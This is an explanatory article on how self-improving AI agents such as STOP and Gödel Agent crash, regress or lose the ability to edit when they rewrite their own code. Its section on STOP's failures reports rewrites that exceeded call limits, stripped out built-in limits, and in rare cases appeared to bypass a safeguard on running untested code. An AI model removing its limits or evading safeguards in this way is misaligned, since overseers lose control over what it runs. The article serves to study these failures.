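# How self-improving AI agents break or degrade when they rewrite their own code

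## What it means for an agent to edit its own code

A self-improving AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to rewrite parts of itself. Research groups have built several since 2023. Most of these agents write software, because a program that can change other people's code already has much of the skill it needs to change its own. The agent rewrites the ordinary code around the language model, while the model itself stays the same. Some of these changes make the agent worse at its work, unable to run, or unable to change itself again.

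### A model, its scaffold and one small edit

The language model that powers an agent is its base model. It takes in text and produces text, and its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set in training. A base model cannot open a file, run a command or remember yesterday's conversation. The code that does these things for it is the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, such as a limit on how many turns the model gets.

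A self-edit is a lasting change that an agent makes to Σ while θ stays the same. If the model writes "the tests are in another folder" in the middle of a task, that note disappears when the conversation ends, so it isn't a self-edit. Adding the same sentence to the agent's standing instructions is a self-edit, because later versions will run on it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from an agent with only two tools. One ran terminal commands, and the other viewed and edited files but could only show or replace a whole file. Someone could point such an agent to the folder that holds its own code and ask it to improve its file-editing tool.

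The scaffold joins this request to a description of the two tools and sends the text to the base model. The model answers with a request to list the folder. The scaffold finds the request in the answer, runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then reads the file that contains the editing tool and writes a new version that can show part of a file, such as lines 40 to 80, or replace a single passage. It has to save this version with the old tool, so it must write out the entire file again, including the unchanged parts. It tests the new version with the command tool, perhaps fixes a mistake, and stops. This exchange between model and scaffold is called the agent loop.

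The version before the edit is the parent and the version after it is the child. The base model does not change, so if the child does better, it is because the same model has a better tool. Such gains can be large. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, put one fixed model into a plain 142-line scaffold, and it solved 2 of 40 programming tasks that were not used in the editing. After three changes to the scaffold, it solved 16. A second model wrote those changes. The agent that writes a change is the editor, and it need not be the parent.

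### From proof to testing

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than today's language models. Its best-known version comes from *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a theoretical problem solver that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful, a far stricter condition than passing a test.

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world. The other, the proof searcher, works through pairs that each contain a possible rewrite and a possible proof. The machine's aim is a number called utility, typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

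u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

It carries out a rewrite only when the searcher has proved that

u(switch now) > u(do not switch, and go on searching).

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later, so a proof that switching now beats it also proves that waiting for something better is not worthwhile. Because u runs to the end of the machine's life, it also includes the effect of this rewrite on all the later ones. Schmidhuber answered the worry that some later self-change might be destructive by pointing out that the first proof already has to account for such changes.

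The machine needs axioms, which are formal statements it takes as given, about its hardware, starting code, rewards and environment. It must also pass over any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and limits on time and memory increase the number of improvements it misses this way.

An agent built on a language model lacks the axioms to prove that most edits to its own code will help. A logician could exactly describe the short code of an editing tool, but the base model reads what the tool returns, and nobody can derive from axioms how billions of weights will respond to a new tool description. Zhang and colleagues call proving that most changes help "impossible in practice". They point out that a testing tool that suits a coding agent in one set-up may confuse it in another, even though extra tools look like an obvious gain.

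Their claim is about most changes, and there are probably exceptions. A proof only has to show which of two options is better, and Schmidhuber gave doubling the speed of a subroutine as an easy case. It might also be possible to prove the benefit of an edit that made file search faster while returning exactly the same text. But most of the edits that interest agent builders are different, because they change what the model reads or what it can do.

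So builders instead test the modified agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically scored tasks. Schmidhuber had also relied on testing before the Gödel machine. His earlier success-story algorithm let a learning program modify itself, measured whether it then earned reward faster, and undid the changes that had not helped. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because such measurement does not necessarily favour the provably best changes.

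Testing does not guarantee that later rewrites will be good. A score is evidence of how a child agent did on certain tasks on one occasion. Zhang and colleagues state openly that their method also depends on the assumption that a child that scores well will be good at writing the next version.

Many systems use the test as an acceptance gate, which a child must pass before the system keeps it or replaces its parent with it. Shah and Kathrotia's gate rejected one of four proposed changes, an increase in the turn limit from 12 to 18. With the higher limit, the agent solved more of the 12 tasks that the editor had worked from but fewer of the 8 tasks set aside for checking, which is a very small sample for judging a change. The agent also used more text than the budget allowed.

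### The two benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a real issue, a bug report or request filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent gets the issue's text and the project's code, and must change the code to resolve the issue. It never sees the tests used to judge its changes. Some of these tests fail on the old code and must now pass. The rest passed before and must still pass, which catches a fix that breaks something else. OpenAI reported in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and rejected about two thirds, leaving these 500.

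OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models could not solve reliably. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Every leading model OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task texts from memory. These problems affect experiments on self-editing less than they affect rankings of models, because parent and child agents share a base model and therefore its memorized answers. They still limit the scores agents can reach, and a scaffold that scores higher might only be better at bringing out remembered answers.

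Polyglot is a set of 225 difficult programming exercises from the practice site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. On the public leaderboard, a model that fails its first try sees the test results and gets a second, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page. Zhang and colleagues counted only first tries, so their scores can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's. Most Polyglot tasks ask for a single-file solution written from scratch, whereas a SWE-bench task may need changes in several existing files, so a clumsy editing tool could do less harm on Polyglot.

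### Patching the running program or editing a copy

An agent can apply a self-edit in two ways, and they fail differently.

One way an agent can edit its own code is to change itself while it runs. A Python function is an object in memory with a name attached to it, and a running program can attach that name to a different function. The next call to that name runs the new code. Programmers call this monkey patching. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that works this way.

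In the second, the agent edits a copy of its code on disk, and a separate program then starts the copy. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this.

If an agent patches its editing tool in memory and the new code contains a syntax error, the mistake is nearly harmless. Python rejects the patch, the old function stays in place, and an agent that catches the error can try again. An error that appears only when the function runs is worse, because the patch is installed and the tool fails the next time the agent needs it, possibly while it is trying to repair that same error. The agent may still be able to work around the problem with its command tool, as long as the loop that calls the base model is intact. If the patch broke the loop, the program can no longer repair itself. Yin and colleagues found that when their agent stopped unexpectedly, the cause was typically an edit to its own self-improvement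 code. Such a stop also erases whatever existed only in memory, so a restart from disk brings back the first version without any later gains the agent had not saved.

With a stored copy, the same typing error stops only the child from starting. The parent's files are untouched, so the controlling program loses only one attempt and can run the parent again to ask for another edit.

The worrying mistakes are harder to notice. For example, a child might have an editing tool that drops the last line of any long file. It starts normally, solves many tasks and may well pass the gate. Once it becomes a parent, it uses that tool to write its own children, and may drop a line from their scaffold. Some systems guard against this by keeping an archive of earlier working versions from which they can pick later parents, so a lineage doesn't have to depend on its newest member.

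### Four outcomes

The editing tool can also illustrate the four outcomes that matter when counting successes and failures.

A child that works is an improvement if it scores higher than its parent, and a regression if it scores lower or fails tasks the parent solved. A child can be both. If it solves ten new tasks but fails four that its parent solved, it has improved overall and regressed on those four.

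A child agent has lost the ability to edit if it still runs, reads files and produces answers but can no longer make a usable change to a codebase, perhaps because its new tool saves output to the wrong place. A crash is more drastic because the edit stops the agent from running at all or halts the improvement loop, for example by destroying the function that starts the next round. A child that avoids both failures still works and can edit itself again, however poor its score.

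It can be hard to tell whether an edit made an agent better or worse, because a base model does not give the same answer every time. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each of 60 tasks. On average it will solve 24, but in about one test in four it will solve fewer than 20 or more than 28, even with no change to its code. So a child that beats its parent by three tasks may be no better than its parent.

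### Three ways to count

Even when outcomes are clear, two failure rates may not be comparable, because researchers can measure failures per edit, per attempt or per run. An edit is a single change to the code. An attempt is one try at producing a child, and it may include several edits, as when the agent in the example fixed a mistake before it stopped. A run is a whole experiment, from the starting agent through all the attempts that follow.

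In a hypothetical experiment, an agent edits its own code in 10 runs of 20 attempts, with 5 edits per attempt, for a total of 200 attempts and 1,000 edits. Twenty of the edits break the agent, two in each run and never two in one attempt, so the failure rate is 2% per edit, 10% per attempt and 100% per run. If the agent notices and repairs 15 of the 20 broken edits within the same attempt, the rate per edit is still 2%, but the rate per attempt falls to 2.5%, and at least half the runs no longer contain a failed attempt.

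Confusing crash rates per attempt with crash rates per run does real harm when comparing two systems. Suppose one paper gives a crash rate of 10% per attempt and another gives 5% per run, with 20 attempts in a run. The second agent looks twice as reliable, but the gap is much larger. If every attempt carries the same independent risk q, the chance of at least one crash in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The first agent therefore has about an 88% chance of crashing during a run, against 5% for the second. Per attempt, the second agent crashes roughly once in 400, nearly forty times less often than the first.

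The regression rate of self-editing agents depends on what is counted, because a run can get worse for a while and still end well. If 30% of attempts produce a child that scores below its parent, practically every run of 20 attempts will contain a drop. But if the system returns to a better version after each drop, perhaps only one run in ten will finish below its starting score. The regression rate is then 30% of attempts, nearly 100% of runs if any drop counts, or 10% of runs if only those that end below their starting score count.

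## The Self-Taught Optimizer: a program that improves the program that improves programs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) ran one of the earliest experiments in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its own scaffold. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, they wrote a 22-line Python program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then ran it on its own source code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) places STOP at the start of a range that extends to agents rewriting an entire codebase.

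STOP's main experiments used OpenAI's 2023 models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the version that appeared at a 2024 conference added the open-weight model Mixtral. All three are far behind current models, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well a model would do today. But later systems still have the design problems that STOP exposed.

### How one round works

STOP's scaffold is called an improver. It takes a program s, a utility function u that scores such programs, and a base model L, and it returns a new program:

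s′ = I(u, s, L)

The researchers wrote the first improver, the seed improver I₀, by hand. It builds a prompt from the program, the source code of the utility function and a request for an improved version. The model must first propose an idea and then implement it. The improver sends this prompt to the model several times in parallel, extracts the code from the answers, scores each candidate with the utility function and returns the highest-scoring one.

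An improver is itself a program, so it can also be the program that needs improving. That requires a utility function for improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over all tasks (u, s) in D

D is a collection of downstream tasks, meaning ordinary programming problems that each come with a starting program and a utility function. To score an improver, STOP runs it on every task in D, scores the programs it returns and takes the average. One round of self-improvement is then

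I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

In each round, the current improver receives its own source code, which the prompt presents as another solution to improve. It collects rewrites from the model, tests each one on the downstream tasks and returns the best, which becomes the improver for the next round. The researchers set the number of rounds in advance.

This nesting requires many model calls. In the settings from the first version of Zelikman and colleagues' paper, a candidate improver could call the model six times for up to six answers each, and the meta-utility tested each candidate five times. Scoring one candidate could therefore take 180 answers. In practice, a round took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per run.

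### The curve for GPT-4 and the curve for GPT-3.5

The main downstream task was learning parity with noise. In each problem, a hidden rule labels a ten-bit string 1 if it has an odd number of ones in certain positions, and 0 otherwise. The program is given 100 labelled strings, a few of them with wrong labels, and has to predict the labels of 20 new strings. Random guessing gets about half of them right.

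During self-improvement, a program's score was its average accuracy on 20 such problems. D contained five copies of the same task because the model's answers vary, and five trials give a steadier average. For the published results, the researchers tested each improver on 50 problems not used during self-improvement.

With GPT-4, the seed improver produced programs that scored 61% on average. Over five independent runs, the mean score rose with each round. A single run could still get worse from one round to the next. Zelikman and colleagues explain that an improver that is better at rewriting task code isn't necessarily better at rewriting itself, and that chance affects every score. The published curve is an average, so it doesn't show how often an individual attempt lowered the score.

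With GPT-3.5, the mean fell. The seed improver had started higher with GPT-3.5, at 65%, than with GPT-4, mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote ambitious programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) improved by at least 3%, though some of the other 22 may have stalled rather than gotten worse. Zelikman and colleagues thought GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable but its implementations were too simple or wrong.

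Mixtral was poor at improving the task programs, but its scores fell more gradually than GPT-3.5's. Many of its edits were small and mostly harmless, such as rewording the prompt or adding documentation, so it had fewer chances to break something.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reviews the evidence behind claims of self-improvement. It rates the result of one comparison, between a seed improver and its self-improved successor on the same tasks, as "mixed". The comparison appears to be STOP's main experiment, and the rating fits that experiment's results, in which the mean rose with one model and fell with another.

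### Moving an improver to new tasks

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better GPT-4 improvers, the product of four rounds on the parity task, and used it without further changes on five other tasks. They compared it with the seed improver:

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the self-improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance (a string puzzle) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
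| Quadratic assignment (placing facilities), modified | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (satisfying many logical conditions at once) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut (splitting a network in two), score not a percentage | 0 | 587.2 | 742.7 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The self-improved version did better on all five tasks, though only slightly on quadratic assignment. This is good evidence that the edits did more than fit the parity task. The model also had little opportunity to fit that task, because the self-improvement prompts contained only placeholders where the downstream task would go.

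The jump from 21% to 75% is weaker evidence that GPT-4 had found a cleverer way to search. The improved program's published code asks for a batch of answers at each of three temperatures (settings for how random the model's answers are), while the seed asks for one batch. The improved program therefore picks its winner from about three times as many candidates, which raises the expected score even if no single answer is any better. I'd guess this accounts for part of the jump, though probably not all of it. *Dalek* (2026) cites a later study by Wang and colleagues in which automatic changes to scaffolds did not consistently beat using more computation on each answer when both had the same budget.

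### How improvers went wrong

In one failure, GPT-3.5 wrote improvers that randomly replaced bits of text in a program, with a small chance for each line. If that chance were 2%, a ten-line program would be left unchanged 82% of the time and a sixty-line program only 30%. The meta-utility tests an improver only on the task programs, which were short, so a strategy could do well on them and still wreck the improver's own longer code.

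Other GPT-3.5 improvers unintentionally returned the program they received unchanged. When most of the competing rewrites made programs worse, an improver that changed nothing scored best and won the round. Given its own code in the next round, it returned that unchanged too. In the terms used earlier for agents, such an improver still runs but can no longer edit.

GPT-4 also made plenty of poor proposals. Many were genetic algorithms, which mutate and combine candidate solutions, but they did this by changing random characters in a program or joining two programs at an arbitrary point. One proposal swapped round brackets for square ones, which either broke the code or made no difference.

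Some faults survive selection because they do not lower the score enough. Zelikman and colleagues print an improver from the tenth round that keeps a list of its best solutions, starting with the original program. A candidate joins the list only if it beats a score already there, a check that the seed improver lacked. But the code creates its prompt only once, before the search begins, so every request to the model contains the original program, and the search never builds on the better versions it has found.

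Improvers also gained points in ways the researchers had not intended. When the experiment did not strictly enforce its limits on model calls, most programs stayed within them at first, but those that exceeded them scored better and so were selected. Rewrites also tended to remove limits written into the improver itself, in the name of simplification. In a separate check of 10,000 first rewrites per model, well under 1% contained code that appeared to bypass a safeguard on running untested programs.

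The first utility function for the parity task also had a bug. It divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test strings, and it gave one program an accuracy of over 1,000% because the predictions were in an array of an unexpected shape. If 20 predictions arrive as a column and the 20 true labels as a row, Python's numerical library compares every prediction with every label. About 200 of those 400 comparisons match by chance, and dividing by 20 gives an accuracy of about 1,000%. Rewriting the improver could not have fixed this, because the bug was in the researchers' scoring code.

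### What the meta-utility measures

STOP assumes that an improver that is good at improving ordinary programs will also be good at improving improvers. The random-replacement strategy is a counterexample. Measuring the second skill directly is awkward because its definition seems circular: a good improver of improvers is one that produces good improvers of improvers.

Zelikman and colleagues offer a way out in their theoretical appendix. It concerns a maximizer M, which is like an improver but needs no starting program. A biased coin decides what happens to it:

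u^λ(M) = ũ(M) with probability λ, and u^λ(M(u^λ)) with probability 1 − λ

Here ũ is the average score on downstream tasks. On heads, M gets that score. On tails, M first produces a new maximizer, and the coin is flipped again for that one. The process eventually ends, after using a maximizer 1/λ times on average, or four times when λ = 1/4. The result rewards both skills, but it takes more computation, and the experiments used the simpler meta-utility.

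The appendix also proves that the meta-utility approaches an improver's true average score as the number of tasks grows. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than

ε = √[(l · ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n]

for every improver of up to l characters, where |Σ| is the number of available symbols and n the number of tasks. At the scale of the experiment this guarantees nothing. For improvers of up to 1,000 characters, 100 symbols, five tasks and δ = 5%, ε comes to about 30, while the scores lie between 0 and 1. Bringing ε down to 0.1 would take roughly 460,000 tasks. The evidence that STOP's gains were real has to come from the 50 fresh parity problems and the five new tasks.

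Three years later, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) tested more directly whether an updated improver produces larger gains. It started from a system that had already gone through one stage of improvement, then continued one branch with the original improver and another with a rewritten one, under the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2, measured on one system.

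### What a broken improver can damage

In STOP the model rewrites only the improver. The outer loop, the utility functions and the downstream tasks stay as the researchers wrote them, so a bad rewrite cannot corrupt the scores or delete the instruction to start another round. The scoring code shown to the model also gives a score of zero to any candidate that fails to load. As long as another candidate works, a syntax error wastes only one rewrite in the batch.

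The protection ends once a bad improver is selected. This can happen because the seed improver compares new candidates only with each other, not with their parent. If all of them are worse than the parent, the best of them still replaces it. If none of them loads, they all score zero, but the seed still returns one, and the next round begins with a program that cannot run. An earlier seed was slightly safer because it returned the original when no candidate scored above zero.

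STOP also keeps only one improver at each step, with no archive to go back to. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that any attempt may worsen performance, which can lead to further deterioration. A faulty improver can therefore waste all the remaining rounds of its run, as the idle GPT-3.5 improvers did, without affecting other runs.

The meta-utility stays fixed, but the model may rewrite the line that picks the candidate with the highest score, because that line is part of the improver. Zelikman and colleagues remark in their appendix that only the seed improver makes the framework favour high scores over low ones.

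## Gödel Agent: rewriting a program while it runs

The Self-Taught Optimizer could rewrite its improver but not the program that ran the rounds and scored the results. Gödel Agent has no such protected part. It can change both the code that solves its tasks and the code that decides what to change next, inside a single running Python program. Yin and colleagues posted the system in 2024 and presented it at the 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They repeated the process 100 times on one benchmark and counted how often it went wrong.

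### Both parts of the agent can change

Yin and colleagues divide an agent's code into two parts. The policy π answers a task, and the learning algorithm I changes the policy. In an agent that people design by hand, π never changes. In a second group of systems, a fixed I updates π. One of these is Meta Agent Search, which Hu, Lu and Clune described in 2024. The rule for this group is

π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t), with r_t = U(E, π_t)

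where U is the score that the policy earns in its environment E, for example the share of mathematics problems it answers correctly. Gödel Agent's rule is

π_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g)

Here g is a goal written in ordinary language. The bigger change is that I now has a subscript and appears on both sides, because the learning algorithm takes its own code as an input and returns the version that will make the next change. If I_t returns a faulty I_{t+1}, the faulty version controls the next step, and there is no separate program to restore I_t.

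The agent's initial policy is a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step. Its initial learning algorithm is a pair of functions that call each other. A decision function sends the agent's code, its latest score and the goal to the base model, which returns a list of actions. An action function then carries them out.

### One cycle of the algorithm

The model can choose from at least four actions:

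- `self_inspect` reads the agent's current code out of the running program's memory.
- `interact` runs the current policy on a set of validation questions and returns the score.
- `self_update` replaces part of the code, in either the policy or the learning algorithm.
- `continue_improve` calls the decision function again, which starts the next cycle.

The program first reads its own code and scores the starting policy, then calls its main function, which asks the model for actions. Yin and colleagues print an analysis that the model wrote at such a point while working on MGSM, a benchmark of mathematics problems in several languages. The policy had answered 45% of the validation questions correctly, using one model call that required a whole-number answer. The model attributed the errors to the whole-number requirement, skipped reasoning steps and confusion over languages. It proposed adding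 a second call to check the reasoning, translating every problem into English, and including solved examples in the prompt.

To carry out this plan, the model would issue a `self_update` with a new version of `solver`, the function that solves tasks. The action function stores the new version in memory under the old name, using the monkey patching described earlier. An `interact` action tests it on the validation questions and returns a score. Then `continue_improve` calls the main function, which gives the model the new code and score.

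The main function calls itself because a running Python function keeps executing the code it started with, even if a different function has since taken over its name. If the main function were one long loop, the agent could replace it in memory and still be running the old loop hours later. Each cycle is instead a new call, which runs the latest version, and the earlier calls stay on the stack until it returns.

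The published algorithm has no acceptance gate. `self_update` installs new code immediately, and the code is scored only if the model calls for an evaluation. On the project's web page, Yin and colleagues write that the system keeps improvements and rolls back regressions, but no step in the algorithm does this. The agent's goal prompt, a page of standing instructions, tells the model to return to the original state if a bug persists, to check that every variable it uses exists, and to leave the inputs and outputs of functions unchanged. Nothing in the algorithm enforces these instructions, so a rollback happens only if the base model initiates it.

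### Scores with GPT-3.5

Yin and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the self-edits and the older, weaker GPT-3.5 to run the resulting policies, because the competing methods had also used GPT-3.5. They ran the process six times on each benchmark, with up to 30 iterations per run. The agent could see its score on 128 validation questions, and they then tested the final policy on 800 new ones. For the science benchmark GPQA, they used 32 validation questions and 166 test questions.

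| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent | Gödel Agent, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension, F1 score) | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MGSM (multilingual mathematics, %) | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects, %) | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, %) | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

Self-editing clearly helped on MGSM, where the score more than doubled and beat Meta Agent Search by almost 11 points. On the other three benchmarks, the 95% confidence intervals of Gödel Agent and Meta Agent Search overlap, so the small leads there are weak evidence of a real difference. A full run of 30 self-improvements cost about $15 with Gödel Agent, compared with about $300 for Meta Agent Search.

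The higher scores in the last column aren't directly comparable with the rest of the table. In those runs the agent had no restrictions, and in some tasks it rewrote its policy to ask stronger models such as GPT-4o for help. Yin and colleagues name this as the main reason for the gain. Calling a better model may be a sensible way to get right answers, but it changes the weights behind the policy along with the scaffold, so the table doesn't show how much of the extra 26 points on MGSM came from better code. Measuring that would require running the starting policy with GPT-4o too, and the table gives its score only with GPT-3.5.

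Yin and colleagues also tested whether a lucky draw from the starting policy's prompts could explain the gains. They sampled GPT-4o 30 times with those prompts, and accuracy on MGSM stayed around 30% throughout, which rules out that explanation. This check does not compare the agent with, say, 30 unguided rewrites of the solver, which would be a harder test of whether the feedback was useful.

### A hundred trials on MGSM

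To test robustness, Yin and colleagues ran 100 optimization trials on MGSM. The agent terminated unexpectedly in 4% of the trials, its performance dropped temporarily in 92%, and it finished with a policy worse than the starting one in 14%.

All three rates are per trial, and each trial is a whole run with many self-edits. If every trial lasted the 30 iterations that the main experiments allowed, and each iteration had the same independent chance of lowering the score, a chance of 8%, or about one in twelve, would be enough to produce a drop in 92% of trials. The same calculation gives a crash rate of roughly 0.14% per iteration, or about one in 700. Shorter trials would imply higher rates, and the real risk surely differed between kinds of edit.

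The figures also overlap, since they add up to 110%. At least six trials must have had a temporary drop and finished worse than they began, and at least 78 must have had a drop without finishing below the starting policy. Yin and colleagues do not say whether the four crashed trials are among the 14 failures.

Some of the drops may be chance variation in a score on 128 questions, and a count of any drop at any time includes those. The 14% figure is less affected by chance and more worrying. The chain-of-thought policy solves only 28% of the MGSM test questions, so the agent had plenty of room to improve, yet one trial in seven ended lower. A program that stored each version with its score and returned the best one at the end would rarely have ended lower, which is another sign that the agent's rollbacks were optional.

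With 100 trials, the crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and the failure rate from about 8% to 22%. That is still more evidence than most groups collect. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* found that only 22% of 90 studies of self-improvement evaluated two or more reruns of the full loop. The 100 trials cannot isolate the effect of a single edit. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) presents a randomized measurement for each modification as its addition to earlier work, including Gödel Agent.

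### A bad solver and a good one

One of the printed solvers shows what a temporary drop might look like. At the sixth iteration of a run on MGSM, the agent's `solver` never called a language model. It split the problem into words, collected the whole numbers and searched for English cue words. It added all the numbers if it found "sum" or "total", subtracted the second from the first if it found "difference" or "less", and multiplied them if it found "product" or "times". It answered 0 to any other problem. Yin and colleagues give no score for this version, but a solver that depends on English cue words cannot have done well on problems in several languages.

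By the fourteenth iteration the solver was asking the model again, this time with a checklist for verifying the answer. The version from the twentieth iteration still called the model, but its prompt now included the strange requirement "Develop clarity with resistant focus on authentic semantic directive flows." GPT-3.5 could probably ignore a line like that. But such text stays in the code until a later edit removes it, and the next edit starts from a program that is harder to understand. Yin and colleagues raise a related worry that an agent might become too complicated to understand its own code, though they did not test when that would happen.

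Gödel Agent successfully rewrote its solver for the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 can make (7 − 8/8) × 4. The original solver got its answers from a language model. After six failed attempts to improve it, the agent replaced it with an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle.

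The program picks two of the numbers, replaces them with the result of one operation, and repeats this until one number is left. If that number is 24, it has found a solution. There are 12 × 4 ways to take the first step, 6 × 4 for the second and 2 × 4 for the last, which makes at most 9,216 sequences. A computer can try them all in a fraction of a second.

An agent that could only adjust its prompt would not have found this solution, however many attempts it had. Being able to replace the whole solver helped because the game has an exact method that fits in 50 lines of code, while reading comprehension has no such method. It also helped that all six failures were confined to the solver, so they delayed the agent but didn't damage its ability to edit.

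In other runs on the same game, the agent kept the language model and built checks around it. Code that verified the model's answers raised performance by over 10%, and a second attempt with additional data raised it by more than 15%. In these runs the agent also successfully changed its own learning algorithm by adding a Python library for tracing errors, better logs and parallel processing. The project page reports a rise from 4% to 78%, presumably from runs of this kind. Runs that began with a weak policy gained more but took longer, and none overtook the runs that began with Tree of Thought, a method in which the model explores several partial solutions.

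### The edit that the error handler cannot repair

When an action fails, Gödel Agent's error handler skips the remaining actions in the list and passes the error message to the model at the next time step. This works well for mistakes in the solver. For example, if a new solver contains a misspelt variable, `interact` fails, and GPT-4o can use the error message to correct the spelling.

The same mistake in the main function has a very different result. Suppose the model writes a new main function to shorten the agent's history before each call. This is a reasonable aim, since the growing history was the main source of cost. But the model misspells a variable in the line that trims the history.

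`self_update` installs the function. The error will appear only when the misspelt line runs, so the handler catches nothing yet. The old main function is still running, and it carries out the next action on its list, `continue_improve`. That action calls the main function by name. This runs the new version, which fails on the misspelt line before sending anything to the base model.

This time the handler catches an error. It drops the remaining actions and moves to the next time step, with a message naming the exact variable. But the next time step begins by calling the main function, which fails on the same line. GPT-4o never receives the message that would let it fix the bug, because the only function that could deliver the message contains the bug. Unless older code outside that function intervenes, the run ends.

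This example is invented, but it would explain why the unexpected terminations typically followed edits of this kind. A new main function might also return without calling itself again, which would end the run with no error to catch, or an edit might remove the handler during cleanup. All of these could happen even if the model understood what it was editing, although Yin and colleagues ask whether a language model can understand that it is part of the code being modified.

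An acceptance gate based on the task score would not have helped much, because the score r_t = U(E, π_t) depends only on the policy. An edit that breaks the main function but leaves the solver intact doesn't change the score, so the gate would accept it. Catching such an edit would take a separate test of whether the new version can still make edits.

Another remedy is to prevent the agent from changing some of its editing code. Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026) summarizes a system by Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang, designed on the premise that self-editing agents must leave part of their editing code unchanged to stay stable. Gödel Agent's crashes give this premise some support, but "must" is too strong because 96 of its 100 trials did not end in a crash.

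### What the error handler was worth

Yin and colleagues removed the agent's extra tools one at a time and reran it on MGSM. The full agent scored 64.2%. Its score fell by 14.8 points without error handling and by 13.4 points without the thinking step, which lets the model write out an analysis before it acts. It fell by 7.1 points without the tool for running code and by 3.8 without the tool for calling a language model.

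The first two losses are large, but they are too close together to show which tool matters more, because the full agent's score alone has a margin of about 3.4 points either way. Yin and colleagues call the effect of the other two tools minimal because the agent can write replacements for them. That seems fair for the language-model tool, but removing the code-running tool lowered the score by a noticeable seven points. Perhaps the agent spent iterations replacing that tool that it could have spent on the solver.

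The ablation reports only final scores, so it doesn't show how many crashes the handler prevented. Even without the handler, the agent scored well above its starting policy's 28%, so it must have made many useful edits before or between errors. The handler probably kept runs going through ordinary coding mistakes, which Yin and colleagues say language models often make. Mistakes that ended a run despite the handler would presumably have ended it without the handler too.

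### Reruns by other groups

No outside group appears to have repeated the 100 trials with a model as strong as GPT-4o. Kakade, Srivastava and Karande (2026) came closest in *POLARIS*. They ran Gödel Agent with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model small enough for two graphics cards, and gave each run ten hours. The original design keeps the last ten steps of its history in the conversation, which quickly exhausted the cards' memory, so they kept only the last five or three tool messages.

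They also built their own version, POLARIS, for small models. It studies only three or five failed questions at a time, turns them into general advice and makes small patches to the code. A patch has to run before the agent adopts it, and the agent gets up to three retries if it doesn't. The table adds up the results over four benchmarks, MGSM, DROP, GPQA and the creative-writing benchmark LitBench:

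| Outcome of the run | Gödel Agent, three messages | Gödel Agent, five messages | POLARIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved on the test questions | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| Updated its code without improving | 13 | 2 | 13 |
| Failed | 6 | 18 | 32 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 80 |

In ten runs on MGSM, Gödel Agent failed five times and finished the other five with no gain. This is much worse than the original results, but it doesn't show that the 4% was wrong. Kakade and colleagues count a run as failed if it runs out of memory, gets stuck in an endless loop or calls tools that do not exist. With a five-message history, the main cause of failure was running out of memory, which doesn't reflect the quality of the self-edits. With three messages, memory was less of a problem, but the agent lacked context and kept repeating the same tool calls. The 4/92/14 figures therefore describe Gödel Agent with a strong editor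 and a long history. With a weaker editor and a short history, it may hardly improve at all.

In the POLARIS column, two in five runs failed even though every patch had to run before it was adopted. Kakade and colleagues had deliberately left out rollback to see how the process behaves without it. They attribute the failures to the limits of their hardware and set-up, but their list of causes also includes policy changes from which the agent could not recover, similar to the edits that stopped Gödel Agent. A slightly larger and newer model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded more often.

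Kim and colleagues also reran Gödel Agent as a baseline for Meta^n. According to Envisioning, it scored zero on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark designed so that memorized skills help little. OpenEvolve, another self-improvement system, also scored zero. This rerun is reported in less detail, and Gödel Agent's zero could mean that the agent crashed, that its edits made things worse, or that the puzzles were beyond the base model from the start.

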